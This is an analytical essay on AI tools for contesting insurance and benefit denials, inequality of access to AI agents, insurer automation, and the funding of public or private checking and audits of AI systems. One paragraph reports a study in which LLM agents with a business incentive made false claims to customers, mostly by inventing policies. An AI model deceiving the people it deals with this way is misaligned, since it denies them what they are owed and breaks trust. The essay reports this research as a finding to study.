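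*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing randomly among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Better checkers may therefore miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they miss may be the same.

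These results don't provide the r in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Some of the agreement may also be harmless, since one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others. To measure the overlap in medical appeals, researchers would need to take denials that doctors had already judged and count how many of one model's misses another model caught.

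Both sides may also use the same model. In *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Anthropic markets Claude to providers that want to build stronger appeals and to insurers that want to process them faster. If Claude misread a clause in a policy, the insurer's reviewer and the patient's adviser might both accept a wrong denial. A patient can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, but she usually can't find out which one her insurer used. New evidence, such as a medical record the insurer never saw, reduces the risk of a shared mistake more than another opinion on the same file does.

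### What money still buys

Free tools can write a letter, but people who pay may get more. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. It argues that agents differ from earlier technology because people can delegate whole tasks to them, and because one person's agents may compete directly with another's. A wealthy person could use premium agents to get better results from hospitals, courts and government offices. The paper mostly offers a framework and predictions, since few people used capable agents at the time.

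Awan and Raza's test shows how a difference in quality between models could affect an outcome. Insurers often require patients to try cheaper drugs first, a rule called step therapy. The researchers withheld each insurer's requirements to see whether the models would address them anyway. In the 16 step therapy cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully addressed the requirement in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14, but GPT-4o in only 8. GPT-4o's letters were polished, so a patient who didn't know the rule could not have told that half of them had a gap. All three models were mid-priced, so the test doesn't compare free models with paid ones, and supplying the insurer's rules might have removed the difference.

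More agents can also help. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding the decisive clause in a long policy, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten agents searching independently will find it. But ten copies of the same model tend to search in similar ways. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the benefits of adding agents shrink sharply when the agents are alike, so a person who can afford fifty may have little advantage over one who can afford five.

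Better agents matter less when a decision depends on a fixed standard. If an insurance policy covers a scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, a cheap model only needs to attach the physiotherapist's records. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect that a "good-enough" tier may serve most basic needs. The quality and number of agents matter more when people compete, as when a tenant's agent negotiates rent with a landlord's.

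For insurance disputes, the clearest difference between free and paid services is that the paid ones include work by people, as at Sheer Health. Free access can also disappear, as Grok's does at busy times. Sharp and colleagues note that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their AI agents, so a bad answer or an interruption hurts them most. An executive whose chatbot fails can hire someone, as Evins did.

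There is little direct evidence on whether poorer and less educated people use AI to contest decisions. Stateline cites an August 2024 poll in which a quarter of adults under 30 used a chatbot for health information at least once a month, but age is a weak proxy for income. Sharp and colleagues cite rapid growth in ChatGPT use in low- and middle-income countries, which suggests that a simple chat window removes some barriers. But many of the poorest American households have no home broadband, and uploading a policy and a medical file from a phone is harder than asking a question. Medicare's app library now lists *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps* that explain people's benefits, but users must first verify their identity online.

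### When the other side automates too

Insurers are also adopting AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. AI could approve clear requests at once, leaving human reviewers more time for hard ones. It could help doctors' offices submit complete requests, which would prevent many paperwork denials. But AI also makes it cheaper for insurers to deny care, and there is little evidence about the overall effect.

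Suppose a human review costs an insurer $40 and saves it $30 on average by stopping some treatments. The insurer won't do it. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the review becomes profitable, and the insurer may require approval for many more treatments. The invented numbers below show what could follow.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong denials | 50 | 150 |
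| Patients who contest them | 10% | 30% |
| Contested denials reversed | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong denials corrected | 4 | 36 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 46 | 114 |

Patients now get 24% of wrong denials corrected, up from 8%, but more than twice as many patients are left with an uncorrected denial because the number of wrong denials has increased. A study of the appeal tool alone would report a large success and miss this increase.

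An insurer can also automate its replies. If each exchange takes a patient two hours and costs the insurer a few cents, six rounds use up the 12 hours that the software was supposed to save her. Shachar calls this an "AI-enabled treadmill". An agent that handled every round for the patient would save her time, but she would still have to wait for treatment. Lenders and benefit agencies can automate their replies too, and the large number of credit complaints has already led the credit bureaus to ask for filters.

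Polished letters may also lose some of their value once everyone can produce them. Cunningham offers a simple model in which a reader sees only

s = q + p

where s is how good the document looks, q is its real quality and p is its polish. Polish used to be a useful clue because careful people tended to supply both. When AI gives everyone polish, the reader relies more on other clues, such as the author's reputation. An insurer might then give more weight to a letter from a famous hospital than to an equally good one from a patient. If AI instead makes it cheap to observe q directly, reputation should matter less. An insurer that wants to pay valid claims has a reason to use AI in this second way, but one that profits from delay does not.

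Customers may soon argue with a company's AI agent instead of its staff. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in 112 simulated cases, including insurance claims and debt collection. Before each conversation, a neutral question checked whether the model could correctly state what the company owed the customer. The researchers then gave the model a business reason to withhold this, without telling it to lie. When the customer was in the right and the model had correctly said so beforehand, it still made false claims about a quarter of the time on average. GPT-5.5 made none and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in over half of these cases. The company chooses the model, so its customers can't protect themselves by choosing a more honest one.

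The most common false claim in most of the domains was an invented policy, which a customer's own AI could expose by looking up the real one if the customer asked. All the simulated customers could look up the policy and the case record equally easily, and differed only in how much they trusted the agent at the start. Among the 11 models that made false claims most often, distrustful customers caught 72% of the false claims and trusting customers caught 32%. The researchers designed the customers' behaviour, so the figures don't predict how real people would act. They do show that being able to check easily protects only customers who suspect something is wrong.

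### Measuring whether the gap narrows

A randomized trial could test whether checking has become more equal, which neither the number of people who use AI nor their success rate would show. Researchers would offer a free appeal tool to a randomly chosen half of a large group of people who have received denials, including enough people on low incomes to compare. Independent doctors would judge a sample of all the denials, contested or not, and the researchers would calculate what share of its wrong denials each income group got corrected. They could also give some participants a human helper to find out how much of the benefit depends on one.

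The result may depend on how the researchers measure the gap. In the invented example at the start, the better-placed group got 12% of its errors corrected and the worse-placed group 2.5%. If AI raised both groups' chance of contesting the errors they notice to 40%, these shares would become 19.2% and 10%. The ratio between them would fall from nearly five to less than two, but the difference would barely change, from 9.5 percentage points to 9.2. The worse-placed group would still notice fewer of its errors and win less often when it contested them.

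A trial with a few thousand patients would also miss the insurers' response, because no insurer would redesign its system for so few people. To measure that response, a developer could release its tool in some states a year or two before others, while researchers tracked how many treatments needed approval, how long disputes took and how many wrong denials went uncorrected in each income group.

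## Whether checking should be publicly provided

A free AI tool can write a patient's appeal, but she may still need a caseworker to find the missing billing code and an independent doctor to read the letter. A measurement of how often her insurer gets such decisions wrong would also help. Governments could pay for all three, but the economic argument for public money is much stronger for the measurement than for the caseworker, because only the measurement is a public good.

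### Applying the public-good test

The table applies both parts of the definition of a public good to different kinds of checking.

| Kind of checking | Does use leave less for others? | Can a seller keep non-payers out? |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling that binds later cases | No | No |
| Published audit or fact-check | No | Only with a paywall |
| Reference data, such as a library of past errors | No | Yes, by keeping the data private |
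| Open software | Hardly, apart from computing costs | Not once people can copy it |
| An hour of a lawyer, caseworker or reviewer | Yes | Yes |

The market may supply reference data, since companies can sell them, but it will tend to leave out the customers with the least to spend. Suppose 1,000 hospitals would each pay $3,000 a year for a library of AI errors, and 2,000 small clinics would each pay $400. If the owner has to charge everyone the same price, it earns $3 million a year by charging $3,000 and selling only to the hospitals, or $1.2 million by charging $400 and selling to everyone. It chooses the higher price and the clinics go without, although giving them access would cost almost nothing.

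A caseworker can't spend the same hour on two people, so the case for publicly funding her time has to rest on fairness or on benefits to others. A right to appeal is worth little to someone who can't use it, and this fairness argument is strongest when the government made the mistake. Others benefit because companies that have to pay for their errors have a reason to make fewer, and because caseworkers notice patterns that no single client could see.

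Passing the test doesn't settle who should do the checking, since a government can pay a university or a charity to do it. A public good also helps some people more than others. If researchers publish proof that a tenant-screening score is unreliable, a tenant with a lawyer can use it in court next month, while a tenant without one may never hear of it.

### The shared infrastructure

Firms under-invest in checking because much of the benefit goes to others. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for certified datasets, standard tests, common audit formats, and registries of how decisions turned out in each sector. They argue that a library of rare failures has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one large supplier can serve more cheaply than several small ones. If each firm keeps its own library secret, firms repeat mistakes that others have already found.

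The paper also recommends paying independent testers to attack widely used AI systems and publish what they find, and giving universities the computing power to join in. Publishing a weakness can help criminals as well as defenders. The paper acknowledges that defenders might not fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them, but argues that secrecy favours attackers anyway. It also recommends blockchains for sharing safety data without exposing private details, although an ordinary database run by an agency that companies trust could serve much the same purpose.

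The registry of outcomes is probably the most useful item on this list for everyday decisions. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study already provides an independent measure of errors in credit reports. A similar study of insurance denials would need doctors to review a random sample. At an invented figure of $150 per file, reviewing 3,000 files would cost $450,000, not much more than some evaluations of AI agents.

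Better measurement doesn't correct anyone's denial, so governments have to consider other options too.

| Option | Who pays | What it mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Free advocates and legal aid | Taxpayers or donors | Lack of skill and time |
| Free independent review | Taxpayers or the company | A reviewer who works for the other side |
| Public institutes and official audits | Taxpayers | Faults that no single output reveals |
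| Public AI tools | Taxpayers or donors | The cost of understanding a decision and writing a reply |
| Liability, automatic review and bulk correction | The company, and its customers through prices | Errors that nobody notices or contests |

### Advocates and lawyers

In 2014, the New York City health department set up a programme in Harlem that pairs community health workers with health advocates, who know the insurance rules and can meet residents of public housing at home. The Community Service Society, a charity, supplies the advocates. Frazier, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income*, examined its records up to 2017. They found 150 clients who had insurance but faced a financial barrier to care. More than half of those who reported their income had less than $15,000 a year.

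These clients brought 22 denials of a service, and the advocates resolved 81% of them. In one case, an insurer refused to cover a special prosthesis for knee surgery, and the advocate found that the provider had used the wrong billing code. In another, a Medicaid plan refused braces for a 14-year-old boy who was in pain. The advocate appealed with evidence from an orthodontist and lost, then found a charity grant of $3,004 to pay for them. A denial could therefore count as resolved even if the insurer never reversed it. Problems also counted as resolved when the advocate had only provided information that helped.

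The advocates did even better with billing errors, resolving 94% of 36 cases, but they resolved only 58% of cases where insurance didn't cover the service at all. They were more successful at getting insurers and hospitals to follow the rules than at getting exceptions to them.

We don't know how many of the 22 clients would have succeeded alone, because the study had no comparison group. Patients who appeal without an advocate often win. The advocates may have made the biggest difference to clients who would not have appealed without them.

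Randomised trials can separate the effect of help from the strength of the case. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied a student-run clinic at Harvard Law School that represents people in disputes over unemployment benefits. The clinic had more callers than it could help, so the researchers randomly chose 78 people to be offered representation and gave the other 129 the names of other legal services.

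The offer had no statistically significant effect on who won. It delayed cases by 16 days on average, according to *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes. About a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused benefits by the state and would eventually win, so the delay probably left them without the money for longer.

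This was surprising because earlier studies had found that people with representatives won these appeals much more often. But those studies compared people who had found help with people who hadn't. Lawyers may pick stronger cases, and determined people may be more likely to look for a lawyer.

Lawyers may still help in such hearings, despite the trial's result. With groups of 78 and 129, the margin of error on the difference in win rates is roughly 12 to 14 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of ten points. It also tested an offer of help from one clinic, and some people without the offer found help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest three other explanations: people who manage to call a legal clinic may be unusually capable, the judges may already help people who come alone, and the issues may be fairly simple.

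Newer evidence on evictions fits the explanation about capable callers. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) compared eviction cases in Kansas City, which gives tenants a free lawyer, with cases in neighbouring towns before and after the programme began. The programme reduced eviction judgments and default judgments, which courts typically issue when a tenant doesn't respond or turn up. A lawyer can make a large difference to someone who would otherwise have missed the hearing, whereas everyone in the Harvard trial had already phoned for help. Kansas City didn't choose tenants at random, though, so other local changes could explain part of the effect.

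Limited help is sometimes enough. J-PAL also summarises a trial in a Massachusetts housing court in which tenants offered full representation were no more likely to keep the right to their homes than tenants offered a lawyer for the day. The short-term service may have been very good, or the court's forceful mediators may have left lawyers little room to change the result. In a related trial in a Massachusetts district court, full representation led to better results than limited help. The value of a lawyer seems to depend on the court. Delay hurts someone waiting for benefits, but it can help a tenant who needs time to find another home.

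A more recent trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, randomly offered free lawyers to people facing eviction in two areas with high eviction rates. The trial ended in April 2024, but its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025), became public only in October 2025. Registration works best before a trial starts, because it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering outcomes later.

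Even a legal right to a lawyer doesn't guarantee that one is available. Wang and colleagues found that Kansas City's legal services still had too few staff to meet demand. PRB's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits* describes a 2025 study of a right-to-counsel programme in which 97% of landlords but only 45% of evicted tenants had lawyers.

### Making the company pay for checking

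Free help reaches only people who ask for it or are found by an advocate. Rules that put the cost of errors on the organisation using the AI can protect everyone else. Catalini and colleagues recommend making these organisations liable for the harm their systems cause. Organisations using highly autonomous AI agents would also have to set money aside or buy insurance in proportion to the possible damage.

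But if liability depends on lawsuits, a company will mainly worry about customers who can sue. Random inspections could remove this bias. Suppose each wrong refusal costs an applicant $500, and official reviewers inspect 5% of all refusals. If the fine is $10,000 for each error they find, every wrong refusal costs the company $500 on average, whether or not the applicant would have sued. At $30 a file, inspecting 5% of 1,000 refusals would cost $1,500. However, a small company could by chance have an unusually large share of its errors inspected, and courts might reject a fine 20 times as large as the harm in a given case.

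Inspections give the company an incentive to make fewer errors but correct only those in the sample. Automatic review gives every refused person a second look without an appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong. If patients contest a tenth of the wrong ones and win 80% of the time, the insurer corrects eight. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 files and catches 70% of the errors corrects 70. At $30 a file, this costs about $430 per correction, which is small compared with the price of an operation but far more than a $50 bill. Reviewing only claims above some amount would save money, but it would mostly leave out poorer people, for whom a $400 bill can be a serious problem.

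The reviewer also has to be independent. If she works for the insurer and has a few seconds for each file, automatic review will mostly confirm the original decisions. External reviewers solve this problem for American patients, but patients have to request the review, and most denials may not be eligible.

When one fault affects many people, the cheapest solution is to make the organisation correct all the similar cases at once, as Australia did with its Robodebt refunds. This works when records show whom the fault affected, but it wouldn't help a rehabilitation patient whose case depends on how fast her leg is healing.

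Companies can pass these costs on to customers, and the burden may fall hardest on small transactions. A $20 review is almost 7% of a $300 loan but a negligible part of a mortgage. A lender might stop offering small loans, which would hurt some of the people the rule was meant to protect. For public benefits, the agency pays for the review, so taxpayers bear the cost.

### Public AI tools

Software that helps people contest decisions is close to a public good, because most of the cost is in building and maintaining it. If that cost $5 million a year and each use added 50 cents in computing, serving a million people once a year would cost $5.50 per person, compared with the $40 to $50 that Claimable charges patients. Catalini and colleagues likewise think costs are falling so far that governments could afford to give everyone access to many AI services.

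General chatbots are already free, so a government would have to offer something better. It might do more good by publishing information that chatbots lack, such as each insurer's approval rules. Frazier and colleagues want every denial letter to include the contact details of a free assistance programme. They also recommend databases of past external appeals, so that patients and advocates can see which arguments worked. Any AI tool could use these databases, including commercial ones.

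If a single public tool gets a rule wrong, all its users get the same wrong advice. A benefits agency shouldn't run the software that people use to challenge its decisions, so a legal aid organisation would be a better host. It could publish the tool's test results and, with users' consent, count denials by company and reason.

*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests treating access to another kind of AI tool as "civil rights infrastructure". The tool is an agent that shops for a person without revealing who she is, so that a seller can't discriminate against her. The people most exposed to discrimination are the least able to pay for such agents. But if all customers are anonymous, an auditor can't compare how a company treats different groups, so these agents could make the company's system harder to check.

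### Government evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so it relies on agreements with the companies.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. A draft bill of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026). That is about what it costs to train one or two leading models. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

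A legal duty to test AI models works only if the agency responsible has enough money to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss deadlines and developers would release models untested.

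Several newer proposals, none of them law, would give the government power to stop a dangerous model. The details in the table come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, from *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test the models | When the government could stop one |
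|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

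The SAFE AI Act relies most on public checking. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so they could catch problems that arise early in development. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. The bill has one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, when several new generations of models may be in use.

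The evaluators in these proposals, like the assessors already working inside AI companies, would focus on the most advanced models, not on tenant-screening or insurance software. A public body that measured mistakes in everyday decisions would need different staff, such as doctors and benefits lawyers, and the power to demand case files.

### Private certification and insurance

The main alternative is to let private organisations do the checking and have the companies that benefit from AI pay for it. Catalini and colleagues describe how insurance could bring this about. A hospital that uses an AI system buys insurance against the system's mistakes. The insurer loses money if the system performs badly, whereas an auditor collects a fee either way. The insurer therefore monitors the system closely, charges more for risky uses and refuses to cover the worst ones.

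Private checkers can also hire experts at industry salaries without waiting for a budget, and customers can switch if one does poor work. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have created steady demand for private checkers. It would have required large developers to get an independent audit twice a year, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn’t Introduced Yet*. Because "large" depended on revenue, a well-funded company with no product yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, could have avoided the audits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that members of Congress turned the core of that draft into a bill in seven weeks. The White House may move faster, since its SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

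Letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants the next contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could address this by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. This would keep private expertise while preventing companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

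Insurance has a different weakness for people with little money. An insurer that covers a company's legal liability cares about errors that lead to claims. If poorer customers rarely file claims, errors that harm them barely affect the premium, and the insurer has little reason to look for them. A warranty that pays customers automatically would avoid this problem, but only for errors that the company or insurer can detect without a complaint.

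Some risks may be too large for any private insurer, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that insurers can't price these policies without standard incident reports and records of what the AI did, which governments would have to require.

### Overload

If help and review are free, more people may use them than reviewers can handle. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition for proper review:

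number of submissions × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' total time

If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds the same number of reviewers each year, the work eventually exceeds the reviewers' capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers and then hiring no more delays this by only 2.6 years. There are signs of such growth. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

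Naito would limit how much work enters review, measured by countable features such as pages, and make people wait if they exceed the limit. In his simulation, this postpones the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. He accepts that well-resourced users could pay to get around the limits. A delay also harms a patient waiting for surgery much more than a company waiting for a patent.

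The argument applies to places where people can submit as much as they like. First appeals can't outnumber denials, so a government can plan for their growth. If patients now appeal 12% of denials, first appeals can grow only about eightfold, which would take around eight years at 30% a year. Insurers could raise this limit by denying more claims, but charging them for each review would discourage that. Credit disputes are harder to contain because one person can dispute the same entry repeatedly.

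### Who controls the checker

How well a public checker works can depend on who is in government. After new leaders took over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025, the share of complaints ending in relief fell sharply at two of the three big credit bureaus. The conflict of interest is more direct when the government itself made the mistake, as it did with Robodebt.

Governments can reduce the danger by funding checkers without controlling their decisions. Victoria Legal Aid, for example, used public money to bring a case that helped end Robodebt. A public evaluator could have funding for several years, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a duty to publish its results. Rights that people can enforce in court also tend to outlast an agency's policies. Private funding isn't necessarily more stable. Meta, for example, stopped funding its American fact-checkers.

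Companies can also shape the rules that apply to them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft serves the company's business interests and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating for them since June. An interested party can have good ideas, but its proposals need more scrutiny from people with nothing to gain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations signed a letter urging the Senate to require independent audits and to let the government, not AI companies, set the standards.

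Industry can also influence government evaluators, who need the companies' cooperation to understand complicated systems and may, in some cases, hope to work for them later. But they don't depend on the company they are testing for their next contract.

### Crowding out and cost

A free government audit could take business from private auditors and leave everyone dependent on one checker. If that checker missed a problem, it might go unnoticed. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That makes sense for a handful of companies, but thousands of firms use AI to make decisions about people, and a public institute couldn't inspect them all. Public test data would help private auditors check those firms instead of replacing the auditors.

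The cost objection is strongest against providing individual lawyers for small claims. Five hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs $1,500, far more than many of the disputed bills. An advocate paid $40 an hour who finds the wrong billing code in an afternoon costs about $160. Both cost more with each additional client, while the cost of a published audit doesn't depend on how many people use it.
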